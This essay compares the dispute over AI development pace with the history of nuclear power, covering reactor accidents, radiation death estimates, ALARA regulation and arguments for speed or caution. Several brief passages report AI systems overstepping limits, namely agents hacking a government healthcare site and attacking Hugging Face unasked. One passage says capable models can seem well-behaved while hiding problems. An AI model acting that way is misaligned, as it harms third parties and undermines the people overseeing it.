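# The Pace of AI Development and the Nuclear-Power Precedent: Racing, Slowing Down and Accidents That Halt Progress

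## The dispute over AI's pace and the reactor accidents it cites

AI companies, governments and researchers disagree about how fast the companies should develop the technology. Haste can lead to a serious accident, which can turn the public and politicians against AI. Delay makes people wait longer for any benefits and may let a rival take the lead. All sides cite nuclear power, but they draw different lessons from it. Some blame its decline on excessive caution, some blame its accidents, and some treat the decline as evidence that societies can restrain a powerful technology when they want to.

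Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Race dynamics are the incentives that push competitors to go faster or cut safety because a rival might get there first. These incentives can make safety efforts backfire. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

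Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause goes further: it is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable models. Backlash is a loss of public and political support after an accident, leading to rules, cancellations or bans that slow the technology. A warning shot is an accident serious enough to change policy but not so serious that recovery is impossible. (One accident can be a warning shot and also set off a backlash.)

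### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A nuclear power station makes electricity from steam, as a coal plant does, but its heat comes from splitting atoms. This happens in the reactor's core, inside fuel rods, which are long thin tubes of nuclear fuel. The heat, usually carried away by water, produces steam that turns a turbine and drives a generator. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat. TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, describes the safe end state as "cold shutdown", with the water in the reactor below 100°C. To reach it, operators have to inject coolant, lower the pressure and remove heat from the reactor. If they fail, the fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material can escape.

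### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped working at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Instruments in the control room showed it shut, so the operators did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

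The operators had no gauge for the water level over the core, since the vessel was normally full. They judged the level from a neighbouring tank, the pressurizer, which looked full enough. They switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate, and cut back the emergency water to avoid overfilling the pressurizer. These steps made sense given the readings, but the water in the vessel dropped and part of the core melted.

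The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the natural background. A chest X-ray delivers 6 millirem, and natural sources in the area deliver 100 to 125 a year. The U.S. Department of Energy reports no deaths or injuries. Both agencies had an interest in a reassuring answer, but investigators at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible health effects. Still, more than 100,000 residents fled, and ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an account on an engineering-history site, calls public confidence in nuclear power the greatest casualty. One point in dispute is whether that loss of confidence stopped reactor construction.

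### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl accident began with a surge of power rather than a loss of cooling. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4, in what is now northern Ukraine, were running an engineering test at low power with safety systems switched off. *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a report by the UN's scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), attributes the accident both to the operators, who ran the reactor in an improper and unstable way, and to design flaws that let the power climb out of control. Steam explosions destroyed the reactor and tore open the building.

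The wrecked reactor released radioactive material for about ten days. Iodine-131 and caesium-137 did most of the harm to the public. About 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 escaped (a petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays per second). The radioactivity of iodine-131 halves every eight days, but it collects in the thyroid gland, and children consumed it in contaminated milk before the authorities acted. The reactor also released about 85 petabecquerels of caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and stays in the soil.

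Some of the deaths are beyond doubt. According to UNSCEAR, two workers died in the immediate aftermath, and another 28, out of 134 with acute radiation sickness, died within four months. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* explains that the often-quoted total of 31 includes one more early death, from burns. By 2005, doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and 15 of those patients had died. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of the cases to radiation, though mass screening also found cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. By 2016 the number of cases had passed 11,000, according to the World Health Organization's *Chernobyl update*.

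Beyond that, the figures are projections. Researchers take the cancer risk per unit of dose from other irradiated groups, mainly the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and apply it to the doses people received from Chernobyl. They usually assume that risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. IARC's *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), a briefing from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, compares three such projections. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv); an average European receives about 20 mSv from natural sources over 20 years.

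| Population counted | People | Average dose | Predicted cancer deaths | Share of all cancer deaths in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 mSv | 4,000 | 3.5% |
| The same, plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 mSv | 9,000 | 0.9% |
| Europe | about 570 million | 0.5 mSv | 16,000 | 0.01% |

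The headline figure of 4,000 deaths in the UN agencies' joint release, in WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), covers only the 600,000 most exposed people. For Europe as a whole, IARC gives an uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 38,000 deaths by 2065 and warns that even this is only an order of magnitude. National cancer statistics will probably never confirm or refute this estimate, because several hundred million Europeans will develop cancer from other causes over the same period. UNSCEAR declines to project a total because no study of adults has produced conclusive evidence of extra cancers at doses much below 100 mSv, so a sum over hundreds of millions of tiny doses rests on an assumption that nobody has been able to test.

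Most of the gap between "about 50 deaths" and "tens of thousands" therefore comes from choices about whom to count and whether to include very small doses. The projections in the table imply roughly one death for every 9 to 18 sieverts of total dose across everyone exposed. The 2 million people around Three Mile Island received about 20 sieverts in total, so by the same method that accident would have killed one or two people, too few for any study to detect. Quoting thousands of deaths for Chernobyl and none for Three Mile Island means using a different method for each, although Chernobyl's toll is much larger by either method.

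The accident also did harm beyond the effects of radiation. The authorities moved 116,000 people out of the worst-hit area immediately and some 350,000 in all, and many found the move deeply traumatic. In the 2005 release, the UN agencies judged the mental health effects to be the accident's largest public health problem.

### Fukushima, 2011

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 and the tsunami that followed killed more than 20,000 people along Japan's coast. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, transmission towers collapsed and cut off outside power. Seawater then came over the seawall and flooded the underground switchboard and the emergency diesel generators, as International House of Japan (2026) recounts. Without power, the operators could not remove decay heat from the fuel, and three of the six reactors suffered severe core damage. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit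 1 building the next day. The tsunami triggered the accident, but the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly blamed complacency. His report concluded that Japan had considered its plants safe and so had not prepared for such an event, according to World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015).

The release was large, though well short of Chernobyl's. France's nuclear safety authority, adapting UNSCEAR's figures in ASNR's *Comparaison entre les principales caractéristiques des conséquences des accidents nucléaires* (2021), gives about 120 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10 of caesium-137, roughly a fifteenth and an eighth of the Chernobyl amounts. UNSCEAR's 2020 review, summarised by the UN Information Service (2021), found no documented harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. The committee does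 not expect future cancers from the radiation to be discernible, which, for the same reason as at Chernobyl, does not mean there will be none. Screeners did find many more thyroid cancers in children than they had expected, but on balance the committee attributes these to very sensitive ultrasound equipment, which picked up abnormalities that had been there all along.

At the peak of the Fukushima evacuation, about 160,000 people were living away from their homes, and about 23,000 still were in early 2026, according to Fukushima Prefecture. The prefecture also records 2,350 "disaster-related deaths", a Japanese category for people who died from the hardships that followed a disaster rather than from the disaster itself. That number includes both people who fled the reactors and people who lost their homes to the earthquake or tsunami, so it is closer to an upper bound on the evacuation's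 death toll than to an estimate of it. Even a modest share of those deaths would exceed any radiation death toll that the UN committee's findings could support. Part of the harm from a reactor accident therefore comes from the response to it, which makes it harder to judge a technology's danger by the disruption that follows an accident.

### Power stations and bombs

The AI debate draws on the history of both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Hatz sorts the literature into four areas, and only one, domestic safety regulation, relies mainly on power stations. Writers in that area ask how a regulator should oversee private operators, who should pay after an accident, and how an industry can learn from near-misses. The other three areas are the early control of new technologies, international security, and international institutions. Writers in these areas draw heavily on the atomic bomb and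 what came with it, such as deterrence, arms treaties and the inspection of nuclear material.

Civil nuclear power is the relevant comparison for the dispute over accidents and pace because it is an industry that sells something useful, has accidents, and depends on public tolerance. The weapons comparison fits AI less well than headlines suggest. Hatz found that scholars tend to avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI, unlike a weapon, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer "technology race" and keep "arms race" for military uses of AI.

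The histories of nuclear power and nuclear weapons overlap. Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, objects to the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disagreements about where that line ran, and that governments settled it by negotiation. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the IAEA, offered to share civilian reactors but also drew attention away from nuclear technology's military uses. The history of reactors offers little guidance on how to compete with a hostile state, and writers on AI turn to the Cold War for that.

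### Where the dispute stands in December 2026

The leading AI companies, including Anthropic under its chief executive Dario Amodei, now say they want a slower pace. The US government wants to stay ahead of China, which is a reason not to slow down, or at least not to do so alone. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article from October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj calls the companies hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. Bhardwaj points to incidents in which firms have already lost control of their models, including one in which an AI system hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a city's water supply. No AI accident is yet as prominent as Three Mile Island is in the history of nuclear power, so people on every side of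 the dispute cite reactor accidents.

There are three positions in the dispute over AI's pace. Advocates of speed hold that caution deprived the world of nuclear power and could deprive it of AI's benefits too. Advocates of a careful pace hold that one bad accident can stop an industry, so even a company that wants to move fast has reason to be careful. Advocates of a pause or an outright stop hold that some AI accidents would leave no chance to try again, and they see nuclear power as an example of a technology that societies managed to restrain.

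The sides disagree about what stopped nuclear power, how many lives and how much energy were lost because of its decline, whether a serious AI accident would affect AI as the reactor accidents affected nuclear power, and whether one competitor can slow down while the others race.

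## The case for speed: caution cost the world nuclear power

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the best-known argument for speed in two essays from 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June, he called the fear of AI a moral panic and the development of AI a moral obligation. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October, linked the argument to nuclear power. Bradley (2023), in *"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, reprints its energy section, where Andreessen describes nuclear fission as a "silver bullet" for clean energy and complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" it. He mainly blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology's backers should show it is safe before anyone has to show it is dangerous. According to 404 Media, he also calls impeding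 AI "a form of murder". His firm invests in AI companies, so he stands to gain if governments accept the argument.

Advocates of speed argue that nuclear power was safer than coal, but fear and regulation made it too expensive to build, so the world burned fossil fuels instead and the pollution killed people. They say strict regulation of AI would repeat the mistake with a more valuable technology. They often make a separate argument that if China carries on, an American slowdown gives up the lead and makes nobody safer.

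### Was nuclear power safer than coal?

Coal plants kill more people every year than nuclear power has killed in its whole history, according to Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026), an opinion piece against the precautionary principle. This is true even with IARC's upper estimate of 38,000 deaths from Chernobyl, because coal's air pollution is estimated to kill well over that number each year. Advisor Perspectives' *Why Are We Failing to Address Climate Change?* (2022) also claims that nuclear power causes fewer deaths per kilowatt-hour than wind or solar. That claim is weaker, because all three rates are small and their order depends on how many of Chernobyl's projected deaths are counted.

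The opinion piece's better point is that regulators who ask only whether a new technology might hurt someone leave out the people whom the existing technology is already hurting. Coal never had to pass the test that reactors faced. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, partly agrees. It finds that governments have sometimes invoked precaution in energy policy because of existing perceptions of risk rather than any evaluation. But it also says that regulation can prevent disasters, and it recommends introducing new technologies gradually and updating the rules as evidence comes in. A government can therefore accept the point about coal and still regulate reactors.

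Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* gives the most detailed version of the nuclear half of the argument. Jason Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technology, summarised and reviewed the book. Devanney is an engineer whose company, ThorCon, develops reactors, so he has a stake in the answer too. He expects about one major accident per 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and he accuses the industry of lying when it promised fewer than one per million.

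In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), an interview by the economist Tyler Cowen, Andreessen says the US should build the 1,000 reactors that President Nixon proposed in the 1970s. At Devanney's accident rate, a fleet of that size would have a major accident about every three years. Newer designs might have fewer, and even at that rate the fleet could kill far fewer people than coal. But the public would have to tolerate these accidents, much as it tolerates plane crashes, and Devanney thinks it would if the industry were honest about the risk.

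### Why reactors became expensive

By Devanney's account, the cost of building American reactors fell through the 1950s and 1960s and began to rise around 1970. A plant that costs about $2.50 per watt of capacity to build can sell electricity at 3.5 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5 cents for coal. American plants later cost two to three times as much to build as such a plant. South Korea was still building reactors for about $2.50 per watt in 2013, so Devanney concludes that they are not inherently expensive.

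Devanney traces the rise to US regulators' use of the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes, as the Chernobyl projections do, that the risk from radiation is proportional to the dose. He objects that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years does much less harm than the same dose received at once. His most striking case is Albert Stevens, a patient in a plutonium experiment who received 64 sieverts over more than twenty years and died of heart failure at 79. By the method of the Chernobyl projections, Stevens should almost certainly have died of cancer. His survival suggests that the rate of exposure matters, but it is little help in judging whether a very small dose, given to millions of people, would kill a few of them.

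Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, defend the LNT model on the grounds that the main international bodies on radiation, including UNSCEAR, have considered the alternatives and kept it, because the rival models lack good data on people exposed to low doses. Some studies put the risk above the consensus figure and others below it. Guerra and Khlaaf attribute the public's fear partly to weapons tests, whose fallout caused cancer in the affected areas. People who had learned to distrust radiation from bombs distrusted it from power stations as well. The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* also criticises nuclear advocates who put all opposition down to irrationality.

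### How ALARA could work as a ratchet

US regulators combine LNT with a rule called ALARA, which requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The rule doesn't specify a dose below which operators have done enough, so what they must do depends on how regulators interpret "reasonably". Devanney believes regulators treat a safety measure as reasonable as long as nuclear power still costs about the same as other electricity. The invented numbers below, in cents per kilowatt-hour, show what would follow.

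| Situation | Price of coal power | Cost of nuclear power before extra safety measures | Extra safety measures | Final cost of nuclear power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Engineers find a cheaper way to build | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| An energy shortage drives up coal prices | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| The shortage ends | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

At the start, nuclear power can undercut coal by 1 cent, so the regulator finds it reasonable to require 1 cent's worth of safety measures. When engineers save another cent, the regulator asks for another cent of safety, and customers never see a lower price. The shortage then raises the price of coal, which makes even more safety spending look affordable. When the shortage ends, coal gets cheaper again but the safety rules stay, and nuclear power now costs 2 cents more than coal.

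This last step is an example of a regulatory ratchet, the tendency of safety rules to tighten after each problem and rarely loosen. Devanney thinks it happened in the 1970s. Oil prices tripled between 1969 and 1973, utilities wanted new plants quickly, and to get approval, nuclear companies stopped resisting their regulators. He adds that the NRC has little reason to relax its rules. It gets no credit for the plants it approves but takes the blame for any accident, and it charges companies close to $300 an hour to review their applications.

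Guerra and Khlaaf say that critics like this have misunderstood ALARA. They say the regulator weighs the cost of a safety measure against its benefit, and can decide that a further reduction in dose is too expensive. Suppose a filter costs $1 million and spares the plant's neighbours a combined dose of 0.1 sieverts. At one death per 9 to 18 sieverts, as in the Chernobyl projections, the filter prevents between 1/180 and 1/90 of a death, so it costs $90 million to $180 million per life saved. A regulator who weighed costs against benefits would probably not require this filter, however cheap nuclear power became. The regulator Devanney describes would require it whenever the plant could pay for it and still match the price of coal.

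So the disagreement is largely about how regulators apply ALARA. Guerra and Khlaaf acknowledge the concern that some regulators minimise doses instead of weighing costs, and that some companies are overcautious because they want approval. They would correct those practices but keep ALARA. Devanney would replace it with a fixed limit and require nothing beyond that.

His book gives many examples of waste. After a forklift dripped slightly radioactive water along a road at a laboratory in Idaho, workers dug up a half-mile strip and hauled it away for burial. The contractor then repaved the road with a local material that turned out to be more radioactive than what the workers had removed. Stories like this show that people made absurd decisions, but not how much those decisions added to the price of a reactor.

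Devanney's more expensive examples mostly concern accidents rather than routine doses. In 1972, regulators began requiring designers to plan for a main cooling pipe breaking completely in an instant, which he says steel pipes cannot do. Regulators also applied new rules to plants already under construction, a practice called backfitting. A 1974 study of the Sequoyah plant found 23 changes that required builders to add a part or to tear one out and rebuild it. The plant was due to open in 1973 at a cost of $300 million, but it opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. US consumer prices roughly doubled between those years, so inflation probably explains some of the increase. Regulations could have kept tightening and raising costs even if Devanney is wrong about ALARA.

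One part of his explanation, that the regulator had no interest in the industry's growth, cannot explain why costs began to rise. The rise started about five years before the NRC opened in 1975, when the regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that nuclear power has a good safety record because of the rules. If they are right, advocates of speed cannot use that record to show that the rules were unnecessary. But a good record does not show that every rule was worth its cost. South Korea's cheap reactors suggest that some of the American spending did little to improve safety, although Korean builders may have had other advantages.

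Crawford found the book compelling but said he did not yet know enough to judge it fully. He wanted to know how much of the price of nuclear electricity comes from construction, fuel and interest on loans. He also noted that Devanney leaves out the utilities, many of which have less reason to keep costs down because they are regulated monopolies, some with guaranteed profits. Energy analysts who want looser rules often name other obstacles too, such as lost supply chains and unreliable political support. Many people who think regulation did serious damage still find "regulation killed nuclear power" too simple, and showing how much regulation contributed requires construction records rather than anecdotes.

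### Would reactors have replaced fossil fuels?

Nixon wanted 1,000 American reactors by 2000. The US built only a small fraction of that number, and nuclear power now supplies about 10% of the world's electricity. Andreessen assumes that the unbuilt reactors would have replaced coal and gas. That is plausible for the 1970s and 1980s, when utilities were expanding both coal and nuclear power. But any estimate of the lives lost depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under looser rules.

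In reply to the manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) argued that Andreessen had picked the wrong technology. Quiggin wrote that the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, almost as much as all existing nuclear capacity. He added that solar power had become cheap after generous early government support, and that markets now drove most of its growth. The comparison overstates solar's contribution, since a gigawatt of panels produces only about a fifth as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of reactors. It is still a good reason to doubt that nuclear power is the only route to cheap clean energy today, but it does not answer the historical complaint, because solar power was far too expensive to replace coal in 1980.

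### From reactors to AI

The Washington Examiner's 2026 opinion article *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* blames regulation for ending American reactor construction and handing the lead to China. It warns that a proposed federal moratorium on new data centres would do the same to AI. Cowen also links the two in a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, where he lists both the renewed interest in nuclear energy and the fact that "we have not regulated AI to death" among recent policy successes.

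Advocates of speed think holding back AI would be a bigger mistake than holding back nuclear power was, because AI could improve almost everything else. Andreessen expects it to speed up medicine, science and economic growth. If AI comes to produce most new inventions, stopping it would be more like stopping electricity in 1880 than like cancelling a type of power station. But the size of that loss depends on a forecast, because many of AI's largest promised benefits have yet to arrive, whereas people in 1970 already knew what a reactor could do.

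Andreessen also predicts that restrictions on AI would keep growing, as he argues they did on social media, where rules against the worst content led activists and officials to demand more and more restrictions. He would therefore regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. A drug designed by AI would need the same approval as any other drug, and hacking with AI would be a crime like any other hacking. This approach works best when someone is clearly responsible for a harmful use, and is less helpful when a developer loses control of a model during testing, before there is any user to regulate.

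The nuclear example supports a narrower conclusion, that AI rules should set specific tests rather than open-ended standards. A law that told companies to make their models "as safe as reasonably achievable" would have ALARA's weakness, because a regulator could demand more whenever the companies could afford it. If the law instead blocked models that failed a specified test, companies would have a fixed target, and legislators could raise the pass mark later only by doing so openly. Devanney wants firm limits, trials of new designs under a regulator's supervision, and anonymous reporting of mistakes, so he is arguing for different regulation rather than none.

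### The rival that keeps going

The argument about China does not depend on what happened to nuclear power. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and urges the West to develop and adopt the technology as fast as it can. Cowen's March 2026 column in The Free Press carried the summary that braking is tempting but "our enemies won't". Cowen does not fully trust his own side, however. In *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

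David Sacks, an AI investor and former White House "AI czar" who still advises President Trump, has pressed the point hardest. In January 2026 he said pessimism about AI was putting the American lead at risk (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of web-page coding. Sacks responded that bans on data centres and government approval of new models were "how you lose the AI race", but he accepted "targeted" measures against particular risks (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*).

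Kimi K3 is good evidence that the American lead is small, which means any delay would hurt the US more, but it is weak evidence that regulation shrank the lead, because the approval rules Sacks was attacking were still only proposals. The AI researcher Gary Marcus makes the same objection in *An open letter to David Sacks*, arguing that China is catching up, but not because the US regulates AI too much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) questions the idea of a race, since a country can gain a great deal from using AI whoever is ahead in developing it.

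The claim that slowing down makes nobody safer is also too strong. American rules could make American reactors safer whatever the Soviet Union built, though they could not prevent Chernobyl. Similarly, US rules could reduce the chance that an American company's model shuts down a power grid, but American regulators have no direct control over a model that a Chinese company releases for anyone to download. The claim is most convincing for dangers that would reach everyone, whichever country's AI caused them.

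The two arguments for speed also weaken each other. If China will develop AI at full pace regardless, American caution cannot deprive the world of the technology, although the US may lose its lead and Americans may have to wait. Cowen seems to hold this view. Asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much" in The Free Press in 2026. But the nuclear argument works only if American caution can slow a technology worldwide. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that US rules held back nuclear research around the world, even though they applied only in the US. If American rules could do the same to AI, the world would have more to lose from them, but the US would have less reason to fear that China would race ahead.

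## The case for a careful pace: one accident can stop an industry

Advocates of a careful pace want much the same future as advocates of speed, and many of them work for the companies that build frontier AI. The two groups disagree about whether rushing would bring that future sooner. A company that rushes has less time to find faults in its models, so a serious accident becomes more likely. An accident could turn the public against every AI company, including the careful ones, and the resulting rules and cancellations could delay AI by more years than the rushing saved, in which case safety work would protect progress. Because this argument depends on how long the industry would take to recover, and not on how many people were hurt, it should matter even to someone who cares only about speed.

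### How an accident could stall AI

CNAS, a Washington think tank, makes the nuclear version of the argument in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), which Just Security published in full. CNAS was addressing the Trump administration, which wanted American dominance in AI and was reportedly about to cut the government's AI Safety Institute. The article treats competition with China, usually a reason to hurry, as a reason to be careful. It warns that a disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust and lead to restrictive rules. American innovation would then stall, and China could overtake the United States.

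In the early 1970s, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and adds that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. These are associations, and other things changed in the same years. Devanney says the cost of American reactors had already been rising for about nine years before Three Mile Island. CNAS also points to Germany, which closed all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima, though the last three ran until 2023.

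CNAS dislikes heavy regulation about as much as Andreessen does, but it expects an accident to bring it about. For a technology as powerful as AI, it concludes, "breaking things is the surest way to put the brakes on progress". It therefore recommends light oversight in advance, with government experts who can test models and a central system for reporting incidents.

Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, argued in 2026 that AI could meet the same fate as the airship. The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship, caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, and Wooldridge argues that the disaster destroyed worldwide interest in airships. The example is imperfect because aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway. Pan Am began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939, so travellers lost very little by giving up airships. Tangermann's *Blast Radius*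 also cites reporting by The Economist that AI executives fear a Chernobyl-style event in their own industry.

Bhardwaj is more concerned with how one company's conduct affects the others. If a company releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards, its competitors may take that as permission to do the same. If the model causes a disaster, careful companies may share the blame. He wants companies to regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences.

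Some AI executives already expect a backlash. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it prepares for a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable.

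### When haste costs more time than it saves

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates how long the delay must be for the argument to hold.

Suppose the AI industry would reach some goal, such as a system that designs new medicines, in 10 years at a careful pace and in 9 years if it rushed. Suppose also that the chance of a serious accident before then is 5% at the careful pace and 15% at the faster one, and that an accident would set the industry back 20 years. On average, the careful pace takes 10 years plus 5% of 20 years, or 11 years. The faster pace takes 9 years plus 15% of 20 years, or 12 years, so rushing delays the goal by a year on average, even though it saves a year if there is no accident.

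The 10 years and the 5% appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel out. What remains is the break-even condition. Haste speeds up a technology only if:

time saved > added chance of an accident × delay an accident would cause

The next table applies the condition to a few cases in which haste saves one year.

| Added chance of an accident | Delay an accident would cause | Average delay from the added risk | Net effect of haste |
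| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percentage points | 20 years | 2 years | loses 1 year |
| 10 percentage points | 10 years | 1 year | breaks even |
| 10 percentage points | 5 years | 0.5 years | gains half a year |
| 2 percentage points | 20 years | 0.4 years | gains 0.6 years |

Two people who agree that haste is risky can therefore still disagree about whether it is worth the risk, if one expects the public to stay hostile for 20 years after an accident and the other expects five.

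Experience is a poor guide to whether haste is worth the risk. Even in the case where haste loses a year on average, the industry has an 85% chance of avoiding an accident and reaching its goal a year early, so the people who rushed will usually seem to have been right. The calculation also measures only time. Anyone who cares about the people an accident would hurt should accept less risk than the calculation would justify.

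A company may still choose to rush when doing so would hurt the industry as a whole. Suppose four companies would normally split the market equally, but one could have the whole market to itself for a year by rushing. It would gain one year of industry profits. If an accident then shut the industry down for 20 years, the company would lose only its quarter of the profits, equal to five years of industry profits. If rushing raises the risk of such an accident by 10 percentage points, the company loses half a year of industry profits on average, so it still comes out half a year ahead. The industry as a whole gains the same one year of profits but loses two years on average, because the shutdown affects all four companies.

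The rest of the loss falls on the three rivals, and their customers lose as well. This makes it an externality, a loss that an actor's choice imposes on others. An executive who expects to leave in five years has even less reason to worry about the fifteen years after that. So advocates of a careful pace could be right about the industry and still fail to persuade any company to slow down out of self-interest.

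### Amodei's reasons for slowing down now

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, bases his case less on backlash than on the harm AI could do directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that building it too fast is reckless. He takes the harm of delay seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

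Amodei says that two developments in 2026 convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build the next generation of AI. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that AI could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

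In a comment reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argues that speed is dangerous in itself. Until recently, people did most of the work of building a model, which left months between releases. Researchers used those months to test what the latest model could do, and everyone else could strengthen their defences. If AI takes over the work, the gaps will shrink, perhaps to days, unless companies deliberately keep them longer.

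In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for signs of those dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if they had even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

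Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four kinds of work he would use the time for:

- running AI systems more safely, which includes monitoring them and keeping them inside isolated test environments;
- alignment, or training models to behave as intended;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- a wider range of tests, because more capable models are better at seeming well-behaved while hiding problems.

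The comparison with 2023 also seems to give a reason to keep going, because if more capable models teach researchers more, next year's models will teach them more than today's. Amodei therefore also has to argue that today's models are already informative enough to make the time worthwhile, and that the next ones may be too dangerous to learn from by trial and error. His examples support the first claim better than the second, which depends on a forecast.

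*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need time at each stage to make sure their next systems will be safe. AI can speed up that research too, but if the checks still take longer than building the next model, someone has to slow development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

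In a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. In the break-even condition, this means that going slower lowers the risk only if companies use the extra time to do this work better, and a company that changes nothing loses the time without becoming safer.

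Amodei also explains why Anthropic keeps building AI despite worrying about the pace. The company tries to set an example that others will copy, partly by competing for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He concedes that the example works best when Anthropic is in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field, so the strategy adds to the haste he wants to reduce.

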